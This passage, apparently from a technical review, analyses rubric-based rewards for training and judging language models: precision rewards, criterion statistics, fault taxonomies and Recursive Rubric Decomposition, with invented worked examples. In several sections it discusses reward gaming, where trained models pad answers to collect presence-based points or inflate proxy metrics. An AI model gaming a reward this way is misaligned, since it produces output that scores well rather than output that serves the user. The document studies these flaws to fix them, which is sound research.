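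Two other studies penalized the length of the model's reasoning or whole output, rather than padding in the final answer specifically. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), outputs grew without limit unless the reward included a length penalty. In *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026), a penalty on long reasoning cut the benchmark score from 24.6 to 20.9, below the 22.8 the model had scored before rubric training.

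### Rewarding precision as well as coverage

The best result in the table above comes from charging for each wasted sentence. Ryu and colleagues' method, FORK, splits an answer into $n$ sentences and calculates precision, the share that are both necessary and correct:

$$P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} N_i\,C_i$$

Here $N_i$ is 1 if sentence $i$ is necessary and $C_i$ is 1 if it is correct. To judge necessity, FORK gives each criterion one unit of credit and divides it among the sentences that address it, so repeating a point earns nothing extra. In its simplest form, the reward combines precision with the ordinary rubric score $R$:

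$$F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Suppose an answer has 20 sentences, of which 12 are necessary and correct, and earns half of the rubric's points. Its precision $P$ is 0.6, $R$ is 0.5 and the combined reward is 0.55. If the model then adds ten sentences, only one of them useful, $R$ rises to 0.55. The ordinary rubric reward would also rise, but $P$ drops to 13/30 and the combined reward falls to 0.48.

On 68.0% of prompts, judges without a rubric preferred the model trained with this reward. Its completeness rose from 4.83 to 5.73 on the 7-point scale, while its factual correctness hardly changed, at 4.81 compared with 4.90. Judges liked the model trained on the judge's overall preference nearly as much, but its completeness improved much less.

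Rewarding precision can't replace rewarding coverage, because a model can avoid mistakes by saying very little. In *From Refuse to Richness* (2026), a reward for factual support alone made one model's answers much shorter within a few training steps. Rewarding only the rubric raised coverage, but the answers' faithfulness to their sources collapsed.

### Missing penalties or overcounted completeness

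Mahmoud and colleagues argue that the model adds too much because the rubric rewards additions and penalizes errors and irrelevance only lightly. Another possible explanation is that completeness carries more weight than the developer intended. If dozens of criteria that check for the presence of content all reward completeness in practice, a developer who wanted completeness to be 40% of the score may have made it 90%.

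The two explanations depend on each other under standard GRPO. If the responses in a group differ only in completeness, reducing its weight shrinks all the gaps between their scores by the same factor and leaves the advantages unchanged. Overcounting completeness changes what the model learns only if another criterion favors less complete responses. In Mahmoud and colleagues' data, absence-based criteria did not correlate with length, so the rubric seems to have contained little that favored shorter answers.

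That favors missing penalties as the explanation, and so does FORK's success, because FORK kept the original criteria and weights, including any overlap. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also tried tripling the weight of critical criteria and setting the weight of duplicate and formatting criteria to zero, but appropriateness stayed at 25.3. However, the only overlapping criteria this removed were those tagged as duplicates. Many other criteria that a longer answer helps to meet kept their weight.

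But missing penalties can't be the whole explanation. When the same researchers grouped the original criteria and awarded points only for complete groups, appropriateness reached 34.9. When the judge read the whole checklist and gave a single rating, it reached 36.7. Neither change added criteria against padding, but both stopped the model from earning separate points for each addition, which should help if completeness had counted too many times.

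To separate the explanations, researchers would need the length of every response in each training group and its mark on every criterion. They could then see how many presence-based marks rise together as answers grow, and whether any other marks fall. Next, they could train four models on the same prompts: one with the standard rubric, one with a cap on the combined weight of completeness criteria, one with a penalty for each unnecessary or false sentence, and one with both changes. The weight freed by the cap should go to existing criteria for the key recommendation, so that the cap adds no new penalty. If the cap alone improves the answers, overcounting was harmful on its own. If the cap helps only alongside the penalty, the rubric both overcounted completeness and failed to penalize unnecessary or false sentences. Researchers could also test the overlap by dropping related criteria together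 during training.

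## Testing a rubric for breadth and overlap

Training several models can reveal that criteria overlap, but it is expensive. A developer can find many faults earlier by grading a batch of responses and studying the marks, and a few by examining the rubric's wording before grading anything.

### Checks on graded responses

Suppose a developer writes five one-point criteria for answers to the question of whether a tenant can end a lease early. An AI judge uses them to score six invented responses. A lawyer who hasn't seen the rubric then rates the same responses, from 6 for the best to 1 for the worst.

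| Response | Relevant to the question | States the notice period | States the fee for leaving early | Clearly written | Easy to follow | Score | Lawyer's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| E | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| F | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
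| Pass rate | 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | | |
| Correlation with the lawyer's rating | undefined | 0.88 | 0.68 | −0.10 | −0.10 | 0.53 | |

The relevance criterion is saturated, with a pass rate of 100%. In test design, a question's difficulty is the share of people who answer it correctly, and its discrimination is how well it separates strong candidates from weak ones, as *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science* (2026) explains. A criterion's correlation with the lawyer's rating is a simple measure of its discrimination. Here the notice period criterion separates good responses from bad ones well, while the clear writing criterion barely does.

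A third check compares the criteria with each other. Relevance drops out because its marks never vary.

| | Notice | Fee | Clearly written | Easy to follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 1 | 0.33 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| Fee | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Clearly written | −0.33 | 0.33 | 1 | 1 |
| Easy to follow | −0.33 | 0.33 | 1 | 1 |

Every response got the same mark for "clearly written" as for "easy to follow", so the correlation between the two criteria is 1. Counting both puts D ahead of A, although the lawyer preferred A. Merging them ties A and D at 3 points and raises the correlation between the score and the lawyer's rating from 0.53 to 0.76. Deleting the relevance criterion changes neither the order nor the correlation.

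Six responses can illustrate the method, but a real test needs far more. With six, the approximate 95% interval for the fee criterion's correlation of 0.68 runs from about −0.3 to 0.96. With 100, it would run from 0.56 to 0.77.

Estimating pass rates takes fewer responses. Yazdani and colleagues calculated them twice, from separate blocks of eight responses to the same prompts, and the two sets correlated at 0.94 to 0.96. Much of that agreement came from criteria that nearly always passed or nearly always failed. Among criteria with pass rates between 10% and 90%, the correlation was about 0.71. Eight responses can therefore identify most criteria at the extremes but give only a rough estimate for the rest. The responses should come from the model the developer plans to train, since saturation varies between models.

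### Why the rubric can't supply its own standard

A developer without a lawyer might calculate the item-rest correlation, which is the correlation between scores on one criterion and the total score on the others. Leaving the criterion out of the total avoids correlating it with itself. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) uses this measure to check test scenarios and treats 0.4 or more as excellent.

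That precaution fails when the rubric contains duplicates. In the lease example, "clearly written" has an item-rest correlation of 0.52 because its duplicate is still in the rest of the rubric. The notice-period criterion, which best matches the lawyer's ratings, has a correlation of −0.13. A developer who relied on this check would keep both duplicates and delete the most useful criterion.

Measures of internal consistency have the same weakness. KR-20, a common measure for yes/no marks, rises from 0.24 to 0.50 when the example's second clarity criterion is added, even though that criterion makes the scores less accurate. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) also warns against treating KR-20 as a property of the judge. It recommends comparing verdicts with trusted labels and reporting, for each criterion, how often the judge wrongly gives or withholds the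 mark. The checks in the lease example would not reveal those errors or show whether a mark depends on the required content. The deletion test described earlier is meant to check that dependence.

### Finding an independent standard

One solution is to produce responses of known quality. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write answers to 30 legal tasks at three intended levels: excellent, good and intermediate. Practicing lawyers graded some sets of answers with expert-written rubrics and compared others in pairs without rubrics. When the researchers compared the rubric marks of answers from different levels, one criterion at a time, about three-quarters of the comparisons were ties. When the marks differed, the answer intended to be better more often got the higher mark.

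Total scores had hidden this because they were spread widely across the available range. Ties don't prove saturation, since two answers also tie when both fail a criterion. Still, the total scores hardly matched the intended order. Their rank correlation with it averaged 0.15 across tasks, compared with 0.91 for the pairwise preferences.

The intended levels reflected length as well as quality, however. In 99.3% of the original comparisons, the answer meant to be better was also longer. When Yang and colleagues rewrote the weaker answers to be longer than the excellent ones, the lawyers' preference for the excellent answers fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. A criterion could therefore score badly on this test because it ignored padding. Answers at different quality levels should be similar in length, or the test will favor criteria that reward adding content.

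A consulting benchmark illustrates the checks on real grades. In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work*, Asthana, Saksena and Sahu (2026) collected 210 reports from three AI research agents. Former management consultants scored each report from 0 to 3 on data integrity, analytical rigor, relevance, execution precision and format. An expert had already revised the rubric to prevent overlap between the criteria.

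None of the five criteria was saturated. The share of reports scoring at least 2 ranged from 43% for execution precision to 76% for relevance. But the correlations between pairs of criteria ranged from 0.45 to 0.74 and averaged about 0.60. Asthana and colleagues conclude that the rubric probably measures two or three underlying qualities rather than five. Since one person scored all five criteria for a report, a halo effect could also have raised the correlations.

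Data integrity and execution precision were the two most correlated criteria (0.74), but merging them would have lost information. Twelve reports passed at least 80% of a separate set of factual checks and scored below 2 on exactly one criterion. That criterion was execution precision in five reports and data integrity in four.

Each criterion also correlated with whether the report was acceptable overall, at 0.34 to 0.55. This is weaker evidence than the lawyer's rating that the criteria separate good reports from bad ones, because acceptance depended partly on the average of the same five scores. The factual checks, about 15 per task, would be a more independent standard.

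### Separating overlap from shared quality

Good responses tend to meet many sound criteria at once, so a high correlation between two criteria doesn't prove overlap on its own. Wendy Yen's Q3 statistic, from 1984, removes the effect of overall quality before correlating the marks, much as Sunkavalli's measure of halo did. If the marks on two criteria are still correlated after this adjustment, the criteria probably share something more specific than quality.

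Yazdani and colleagues ran a similar analysis on training rubrics, measuring how much the mark on one criterion helps to predict the mark on another. They found that overall quality explained 73% to 85% of this shared information. Among pairs of criteria with the most similar wording, the share with redundancy that overall quality didn't explain was 3.4 to 11.9 percentage points above the rate expected by chance. Among pairs with the least similar wording, it was within 0.7 points of that rate.

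Similar wording is therefore modest evidence of overlap. The result for dissimilar pairs offers limited reassurance, because the analysis estimated quality from the same marks. If most of a rubric's criteria reward completeness, the estimate of quality will largely measure completeness too. Subtracting that estimate would then remove the overlap the developer is trying to find.

### Checks on the wording

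Checking a rubric's wording takes less work because it doesn't require any responses. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that a classifier could predict a judge's verdicts better than chance from the rubric's text alone. This may only be because some criteria are recognizably easy, but even that would help a developer spot criteria that might saturate.

RIFT, a taxonomy that Aich and colleagues present in the October 2026 version of their guide, is the most detailed account of rubric faults. They derived it from 255 expert annotations of 85 rubrics. Its nine faults are vague evaluative language, facts the judge can't check, bundled requirements, missing requirements, needless strictness, redundancy, rewards for surface features, criteria for the wrong objective, and weights that don't match importance.

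Three of them are especially relevant to breadth and overlap. The definitions and faulty examples below are quotes from the guide's appendix. The last column paraphrases its sound examples, some of which are for different tasks.

| Fault | Definition | Faulty example | Sound example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-atomic | "bundled (non-atomic) criteria that prevent consistent partial credit" | "Summary is clear, accurate, comprehensive, concise, and engaging" (10 points) | Separate points for the answer, each of two supporting reasons, and the length |
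| Redundant | "two or more rubric criteria substantially evaluate the same underlying requirement" | "Clear writing", "Clarity of prose" and "Writing is easy to understand" (5 points each) | Separate points for supported claims, good organization and stated limitations |
| Hackable | "a responder could easily achieve a top score by inflating proxy metrics" | "At least 10 pros" and "At least 10 cons" (5 points each) | One point for each of five study tips, if it repeats no other tip and shows how to apply it |

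Non-atomic criteria are the compound criteria described in earlier sections. Hackable criteria resemble the presence-based criteria that encourage padding, because a response can satisfy either kind by adding more of something.

To test for redundancy, the guide suggests imagining the rubric without one of its criteria. If the rubric would still evaluate the same things and only the distribution of points would change, that criterion is redundant. The guide makes an exception when one criterion is a prerequisite for another but measures something distinct, as with "code compiles" and "passes tests". This is sensible advice about which criteria to keep, but their weights still need attention, because a program that doesn't compile will lose the points for both.

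RIFT has no category for criteria that fail to separate responses. Its notes on hackability mention a "Low Signal" label for generic rubrics, but that label isn't one of its nine categories. A check that reads only the rubric couldn't apply the label reliably, because whether a criterion separates responses depends on which responses the judge grades.

### Detecting faults planted in good rubrics

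Aich and colleagues tested whether measurements of the text can identify these faults by planting them in 60 rubrics written by human experts. Half the rubrics came from GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, and half from Terminal-Bench, which tests computing tasks. For each of eight faults, a language model or a simple program corrupted half of the criteria in every rubric, giving 480 versions. Another 240 versions of 15 rubrics had a quarter or three-quarters of their criteria corrupted. The researchers tested the ninth fault, badly chosen weights, separately.

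The researchers then calculated 17 signals for each rubric, including the number of criteria and ratings of their relevance. The redundancy signal uses cosine similarity, a measure of closeness that reaches 1 for an exact match. It is the average similarity of all pairs of criteria that score at least 0.8, or zero if there are no such pairs.

This signal rose by 0.64 standard deviations (an effect size, or *d*, of +0.64) when the researchers planted redundancy, and it showed no significant change for the other seven faults. But it detects only whether a rubric has duplicates, not how many, and it stayed flat as the researchers added more. Under the formula, a rubric with one pair at 0.95 and a rubric with ten such pairs both score 0.95.

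The planted duplicates were also the easiest kind to find, because the model that wrote them had to paraphrase a criterion so that any response meeting one version would meet the other. The test doesn't show whether the signal can detect criteria that overlap only because longer answers meet all of them, such as criteria about examples, definitions and exceptions.

Merging criteria exposed a more serious problem. Weighted relevance, which measures how closely the average criterion relates to the task's objectives, rose sharply when the researchers combined pairs of criteria (*d* = +1.50). It rose further as they combined more. Its formula is

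$$\text{weighted relevance} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\sum_j W_j\,\bar R_{ij}$$

where $M$ is the number of criteria, $W_j$ is the weight of objective $j$, and $\bar R_{ij}$ is how relevant criterion $i$ is to that objective, from 0 to 1.

Suppose the lease question has two equally important objectives, explaining the notice period and explaining the fee. If the rubric has one criterion for each, every criterion is fully relevant to one objective and irrelevant to the other, so average relevance is 0.5. A single criterion requiring both explanations is fully relevant to both objectives, so the average rises to 1, even though the judge can no longer give credit for one explanation without the other. Training a model to write rubrics with high average relevance would therefore encourage compound criteria. Aich and colleagues recommend always reporting the number of criteria alongside relevance.

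Hackable criteria were easier to catch. The researchers had GPT-5.5 play five experts suited to each task, such as a cardiologist and a paramedic for a review of emergency heart care, and asked each whether a criterion was essential. The content validity ratio turns their votes into a score:

$$\text{CVR} = \frac{n_e - N/2}{N/2}$$

Here $n_e$ is the number of experts who consider the criterion essential and $N$ is the size of the panel. If four of five experts consider it essential, the ratio is 0.6. The average ratio fell steeply when hackable criteria replaced sound ones (*d* = −2.83), and a panel of three other models gave a similar result (−2.51). Vague evaluative language, probably the most common source of broad criteria, reduced relevance only slightly.

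### Can a model name the fault?

A statistical classifier that combined all 17 signals identified the planted fault 75.0% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance. When Claude Opus 4.8 was given the task and the rubric and asked to name the fault directly, it was right 56.7% of the time. It recognized only 18% of the original rubrics as sound.

That second figure is a warning that a model asked to criticize a rubric will usually find something to criticize. Some of its complaints may have been justified, though, because the expert rubrics in the experiment were only assumed to have no faults before they were corrupted.

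The 18-point gap between the two methods probably exaggerates the advantage of the signals. The classifier learned from labeled examples and used the change in each signal from the original rubric to the corrupted one. The model saw only the corrupted version and had no labeled examples. For instance, the strongest sign of redundancy was an average increase of 7.3 criteria, not the similarity signal, and a developer with a single rubric couldn't observe that increase. Aich and colleagues acknowledge that diagnosing a rubric without a clean original would require typical values from many rubrics for comparison.

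Real rubrics often have several faults, but each corrupted version had only one. If a rubric has both duplicates and compound criteria, its length may look normal because the duplicates raise the number of criteria and the compound criteria lower it. The researchers also didn't train a model on any of the corrupted rubrics, so the size of a signal doesn't indicate how much harm the fault would do in training.

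### Weights in the wrong order

Checking the text of each criterion separately misses faults in the weights. Aich and colleagues therefore compared how each expert rubric's criteria ranked by weight and by content validity ratio, a measure of how essential the panel considered each criterion. They could compare only 48 of the 60 rubrics because the panel had rated every criterion equally in the other 12. The average rank correlation was only +0.195, and it was negative in 10 rubrics, which tended to give more weight to criteria the panel considered less essential.

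In one example from the guide, a memo must recommend whether to freeze a software release. The rubric gives 5 points each for the filename, a particular statistic and clear headings, but only 1 for the correct recommendation. A memo with the wrong recommendation can therefore earn 15 of the 16 points.

The finding about the 10 rubrics is less certain than that example because the panel was simulated. Human specialists wrote the weights, and some of the disagreements may come from knowledge the panel lacked. Reversing the order of criteria that differ only slightly in importance could also have little effect on scores. On average, criteria that most of the panel considered essential still carried 83.5% of the weight.

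Comparing individual weights also misses double counting, because several overlapping criteria can each have a suitably low weight but together outweigh a more important one. A developer should therefore also compare each quality's effective weight with its intended importance.

### Choosing a smaller set of criteria

Testing can also help a developer choose criteria from a large pool. *CalibratedRubric* (Chen, Sun et al., 2026) first removes criteria that judges apply inconsistently, then selects the remaining criteria that best distinguish the systems being evaluated.

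Requiring judges to agree on every response would remove too many criteria. If three judges each make independent errors 4.5% of the time, they agree on a yes/no mark about 87% of the time. They agree on all of ten responses only 25% of the time, and on all of twenty only about 6%. Adding systems to the comparison would therefore eliminate more criteria, regardless of how useful they were.

Chen and colleagues instead estimate how measurable a criterion is:

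$$\hat q = \frac{1 + n_{\text{agree}}}{2 + n_{\text{total}}}$$

If all three judges agree on 13 of 15 responses, the estimate is 14/17, or 0.82, and the criterion passes the strictest threshold of 0.80. If they agree on 12, the estimate is 0.76 and the criterion fails. On the legal tasks from *JudgmentBench*, this filter raised agreement between the judges' majority verdict and human labels from 0.604 to 0.743 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement.

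The gain comes partly from discarding the criteria that are hardest to judge, and the filter can't remove errors that the judges share. On those legal tasks, the AI judges marked 56% to 63% of criteria as met, while humans marked 47%. The filter also doesn't catch saturation: a criterion like "Is relevant to the question" would pass the filter easily, since every judge would agree on it.

The selection step deals with saturation through item response theory, a method from educational testing that some researchers also use to compute training rewards. It estimates the ability of each system and the difficulty of each criterion together. The probability that a system with ability $\theta$ meets a criterion, and the information that the criterion provides about the system, are

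$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}, \qquad I = a^2 P(1-P)$$

where $b$ is the criterion's difficulty and $a$ its discrimination. With $a = 1$, this is the same variance that Tyagi and colleagues use to measure a criterion's usefulness, so it peaks at 0.25 and a saturated criterion provides no information.

The method then adds criteria one at a time. At each level of ability, the value of adding a criterion is

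$$\log\left(1 + \frac{I_{\text{new}}}{1 + I_{\text{chosen}}}\right)$$

where $I_{\text{chosen}}$ is the information from the criteria already selected. A criterion with 0.25 units of information is worth 0.22 at the start but only 0.05 once the others supply 4 units. The method averages this value over the range of abilities, so it favors criteria that distinguish systems the current selection can't yet separate.

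On financial tasks that called for a recommendation, the method needed 49 criteria to reach a rank correlation of 0.95 with the ranking from a separate half of the pool, while random selection needed 131. On financial tasks that called for evidence, it needed 28 criteria and random selection needed 51. The method also beat random selection on the other four datasets. But a simpler model that gives every criterion the same discrimination fitted at least as well on five of the six datasets, so most of the benefit probably came from choosing criteria of suitable difficulty.

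The calculation reduces the value of a duplicate criterion, but it reduces the value of an unrelated criterion with the same difficulty and discrimination by just as much, so it doesn't detect redundancy directly. Item response theory also assumes that criteria are independent once a system's ability is known, and Chen and colleagues left the Q3 check of that assumption for later work. They judge a selection by how well it reproduces the ranking from other criteria in the same pool, so if the pool counts thoroughness three times, a much shorter rubric drawn from it could have the same bias.

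## Splitting broad criteria and removing overlaps

When tests reveal a broad criterion, a developer can replace it with narrower ones. If two criteria overlap, the developer can delete one. Doing this for thousands of prompts requires automation. The most detailed automated method is Recursive Rubric Decomposition (RRD), which Shen and colleagues developed at Meta. RRD has made AI judges more accurate in several tests, but some of its published rubrics contain overlaps that its filters should have removed.

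### How Recursive Rubric Decomposition works

RRD builds a rubric for one prompt at a time.

1. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro each write four responses to the prompt.
2. A language model reads the prompt and these eight responses, then writes a first list of criteria.
3. An AI judge marks every response on every criterion.
4. If more than two responses meet a criterion, the model writes two narrower criteria to take its place.
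5. Filters reject unsuitable proposals. One rejects any criterion that favors responses from a small model, Llama-3-8B, over those from the much stronger GPT-4o. Others reject criteria that contradict or overlap with the rest of the list.
6. Steps 3 to 5 repeat, so the model also splits new criteria that are still broad. The process stops after fifteen rejected proposals.

A language model decides whether two criteria overlap. Its instructions define criteria as overlapping if they have the same intent, if one is a special case of the other, or if an existing criterion covers at least 70% of the new one's meaning.

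On JudgeBench, the average rubric grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20, with little growth after the third round. Shen and colleagues justify the procedure with the error bound described earlier, which falls as a rubric gains criteria that favor the better response and don't repeat each other's errors.

RRD splits even a criterion that four of the eight responses meet, though it distinguishes 16 of the 28 possible pairs of responses, the most any yes/no criterion can. It does not split a criterion that two responses meet, which distinguishes 12 pairs, or one that no response meets, which distinguishes none. The finished rubrics therefore lean toward criteria that even strong models usually fail.

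### How much of the judging gain comes from splitting

Shen and colleagues tested two judges, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B, each using rubrics it had written. The table shows how often each judge picked the better response.

| Rubric | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, PPE | Llama, JudgeBench | Llama, PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 67.1% | 57.4% | 66.9% |
| Written from the prompt alone | 42.9% | 55.2% | 41.5% | 56.7% |
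| Written after reading responses | 66.8% | 64.7% | 56.0% | 65.9% |
| RRD, equal weights | 70.0% | 71.2% | 61.1% | 68.2% |
| RRD, correlation-aware weights | 73.3% | 73.7% | 64.8% | 70.9% |

The main result is a 17.7-point gain for GPT-4o on JudgeBench. A rubric written in one pass after reading the sample responses, before any splitting, accounted for 11.2 points. Splitting and filtering the criteria added 3.2, and weighting them to account for correlations added the other 3.3.

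In the other three columns, however, the one-pass rubric scored 1.0 to 2.4 points lower than using no rubric, while splitting and filtering added 2.3 to 6.5 points. All of the improvement on PPE therefore came from splitting and filtering the first list.

JudgeBench has only 350 pairs, so each score has a margin of error of about 5 points. The 3.2 points from splitting amount to about 11 pairs. Testing both rubrics on the same pairs gives a more precise comparison than using separate samples, but a difference of 11 pairs would be hard to distinguish from chance unless the rubrics disagreed on fewer than about 33. The PPE results are more precise because Shen and colleagues used about 10,200 pairs, which puts the margin of error below 1 point.

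The result also depends on how many rejections the process allows before it stops. With equal weights, GPT-4o scored 68.6% on JudgeBench with a limit of five rejections, 67.4% with ten, 70.0% with fifteen and 66.3% with twenty. The last score is below the one-pass rubric's 66.8%. The limit of fifteen scored best on the same benchmark that the table reports, so 70.0% may be somewhat optimistic. With correlation-aware weights, the scores varied less, from 71.4% to 73.3%.

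The choice of models that supply the sample responses matters more than either. The next table gives GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench with different samples.

| Source of the sample responses | Equal weights | Correlation-aware weights |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.0% | 73.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.6% | 72.4% |
| GPT-4o | 57.4% | 62.3% |
| GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B | 54.3% | 60.3% |

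When GPT-4o wrote its rubrics from its own responses, RRD with equal weights was only 1.8 points better than no rubric. Shen and colleagues think the model benefits from seeing different styles of reasoning. Another possibility is that Gemini's responses were more often correct and the rubrics revealed their answers to the judge. JudgeBench questions have correct answers, and although the instructions forbid criteria that answer the question, some come close. In one published example, a criterion in the final rubric restates the legal rule given in one of a law question's ten answer options, which gives the judge a strong hint about which option to prefer. Giving the judge Gemini's responses without any rubric would show how much of the gain comes from this.

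Ties may explain why rubrics written from the prompt alone did worse than guessing. Shen and colleagues state that a response wins only if its score is strictly higher. Suppose a rubric ties on 30% of pairs and is right on 60% of the rest. Its accuracy is 42% if ties count as errors and 57% if they earn half credit. Going from 7 criteria to 20 makes ties less likely, so if ties counted as errors, longer rubrics would gain some accuracy even if the added criteria were no better.

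### Tests by other research groups

*RubricArmor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared RRD with other ways of writing rubrics, giving ties half credit. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote all the rubrics and GPT-4.1-mini applied them. The table compares equal-weight RRD with a rubric written from the prompt alone, on JudgeBench and two other sets of response pairs.

| Pairs | Prompt-only rubric | RRD | Change in points |
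|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench, knowledge | 62.0% | 72.6% | +10.6 |
| JudgeBench, reasoning | 53.7% | 67.8% | +14.1 |
| JudgeBench, mathematics | 70.6% | 77.8% | +7.2 |
| JudgeBench, coding | 69.2% | 70.6% | +1.4 |
| RM-Bench, mathematics | 77.6% | 83.7% | +6.1 |
| RM-Bench, code | 69.0% | 66.1% | −3.0 |
| RM-Bench, chat | 64.4% | 60.0% | −4.4 |
| RM-Bench, safety | 89.9% | 80.9% | −9.0 |
| RewardBench, hard chat | 74.7% | 69.7% | −4.9 |

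RRD did better on every part of JudgeBench, the benchmark Shen and colleagues had tuned it on, but worse on four of the other five sets. The average rose only from 70.1% to 72.1%. One possible reason for the losses in chat and safety is that narrow criteria drawn from sample responses mostly reward responses for including particular content, whereas the better reply to a dangerous request may be a short refusal.

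*Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) reproduced RRD on RubricBench, whose pairs are deliberately hard to tell apart. RRD scored 57.6%, compared with 59.0% when the same judge wrote a rubric from the prompt alone and 83.1% with rubrics written by people. So the judge could apply good criteria, but splitting didn't produce them. RRD helped on chat (65.3% against 54.7%) and hurt on science and mathematics (56.8% against 64.4%). The RubricArmor comparison found the reverse, so it isn't yet clear which subjects suit RRD.

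Both teams were promoting their own methods and had little reason to make RRD perform as well as possible. Sun and colleagues' version also ended with an average of 10.4 criteria, about half as many as in the original JudgeBench experiment, which may have weakened it. It still needed about 238 judgments of sample responses for each prompt.

*From Structure to Validity* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether splitting finds criteria that a model would otherwise miss. It compares rubrics that a model built by repeated splitting with flat lists that the same model wrote in one go, based on how many expert-written criteria each rubric covered. One AI judge found that splitting covered 57.4% of the expert criteria and a single flat list covered 52.2%. A second judge put the figures at 43.9% and 42.1%.

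Splitting requires more calls to the model, so Qian and colleagues also generated one flat list for each call that splitting used. The lists' coverage averaged 56.8% and 41.1%, slightly below the figures for splitting. But averaging doesn't combine the results of all the calls, as a tree of criteria does. The fairer comparison would merge the flat lists and remove duplicates. Without that comparison, the experiment can't show that splitting finds more than repeating the same request.

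### Results in training

Shen and colleagues also used RRD rubrics as rewards to train Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B with Dr. GRPO on 4,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. With RRD, the reward rose by up to 160% for Qwen and 60% for Llama, compared with 10% to 20% for earlier rubric methods.

These percentages aren't comparable because each model's reward came from its own rubric. Suppose an untrained model scores 0.30 on a narrow rubric and 0.75 on a broad one. On the narrow rubric, a 160% rise takes it to 0.78. On the broad rubric, a perfect score of 1 would be a rise of only 33%. If scores can't exceed 1, a 160% rise is possible only from a starting score below 0.39. RRD makes low starting scores likely because it keeps splitting criteria until few of the sample responses meet them.

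Benchmarks that score every model in the same way are a better guide. The table shows the overall results.

| Reward in training | BiGGen Bench, Qwen | BiGGen Bench, Llama | HealthBench-Hard, Qwen | HealthBench-Hard, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 77.9 | 67.0 | 55.9 | 37.1 |
| Rubric written after reading responses | 79.2 | 66.9 | 59.3 | 47.2 |
| RRD, equal weights | 81.3 | 68.6 | 60.1 | 47.6 |
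| RRD, correlation-aware weights | 82.8 | 71.1 | 61.7 | 49.3 |

On HealthBench-Hard, the one-pass rubric produced most of the improvement, 3.4 of 5.8 points for Qwen and 10.1 of 12.2 for Llama. Splitting and filtering added only 0.8 points for Qwen and 0.4 for Llama, compared with 2.1 and 1.7 on BiGGen Bench. The weights added 1.5 to 2.5 points for both models on both benchmarks. The HealthBench-Hard scores are useful only for comparisons within the table, because Fan and Yoon's accuracy scores for Qwen3-4B on the same subset were far lower.

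The choice of Dr. GRPO may have favored RRD. Saturated criteria shrink every advantage under that algorithm, so a rubric with few of them changes the model more at each step. A higher learning rate might have given the one-pass rubric some of the same benefit. Still, the gains went beyond covering more content. With the correlation-aware weights, Qwen's score on HealthBench-Hard rose by 12.5 points for completeness, 5.5 for accuracy and 16.0 for following instructions.

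### How seven criteria for a short email became thirty

In one of Shen and colleagues' published examples, a user who sells website speed optimization to owners of online shops asks for a sales email that is as short as possible and focused on the money they will make. The first list has seven criteria, including a 100-word limit, and the final list has thirty.

| What the criteria reward | First list | Final list |
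|---|---|---|
| Brevity | 1 | 1 |
| Leaving out jargon or generic claims | 2 | 0 |
| Better search rankings | 0 | 2 |
| Personalization | 0 | 3 |
| Studies, statistics or case studies | 0 | 3 |
| A free audit or report | 0 | 2 |
| An analogy or metaphor | 0 | 2 |
| Other qualities | 4 | 17 |

With equal weights, brevity falls from 14% of the score to 3%, and nearly all the other criteria reward adding something. The brevity criterion also becomes vaguer, changing from a 100-word limit to "succinct yet informative" language.

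An invented email has the subject line "Slow site, lost sales" and reads: "Hi [Name], every second [Company]'s site takes to load costs you sales. I speed up online stores so more visitors buy. Reply for a free speed report." It meets all seven original criteria but, on a generous reading, only ten of the final thirty. A second email is 400 words long and meets every final criterion except brevity. It fails the original criterion on length and probably the one on avoiding implementation details.

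| | First list | Final list |
|---|---|---|
| Short email | 7/7 = 1.00 | 10/30 = 0.33 |
| Long email | 5/7 = 0.71 | 29/30 = 0.97 |

The final rubric prefers the email that ignores the user's main instruction. In training, it would reward the padding described earlier.

The final list also counts some qualities twice. One criterion rewards saying that a faster site improves search rankings and so helps revenue, and the next rewards saying that it improves search rankings and so brings in more visitors. A single sentence could earn both points, while the email earns only one for being short. Two of the personalization criteria overlap just as much, since both reward tailoring the offer to the recipient's niche.

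Other examples have similar faults. The rubric for an essay about monkeys grows from 7 criteria to 33, two of which reward describing how monkeys support biodiversity by interacting with other species. For a question about Greek influence on science, the first list penalizes attributing modern ideas such as peer review to the Greeks, but the final list rewards explaining how Greek debate shaped peer review.

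RRD can add irrelevant criteria even for a very simple question. To show that it adds few criteria to an easy task, Shen and colleagues use a question that asks how many apples are left if there are ten today and one was eaten yesterday. The correct answer is ten. RRD adds only two criteria, but both reward imaginative storytelling, so a plain correct answer can earn at most six points out of eight.

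### Why the overlap filter misses so much

The 70% limit is only approximate, because the language model gives a yes-or-no answer without measuring how much meaning two criteria share. Its task also gets harder as the list grows, because 7 criteria form 21 pairs and 30 form 435.

A missed overlap also delays the end of the process, because only rejected proposals count toward the limit of fifteen. Suppose the model has run out of new ideas and every further proposal is a duplicate. If the filter catches a share $q$ of them, the average number that it lets through before the process stops is

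$$15 \times \frac{1-q}{q}$$

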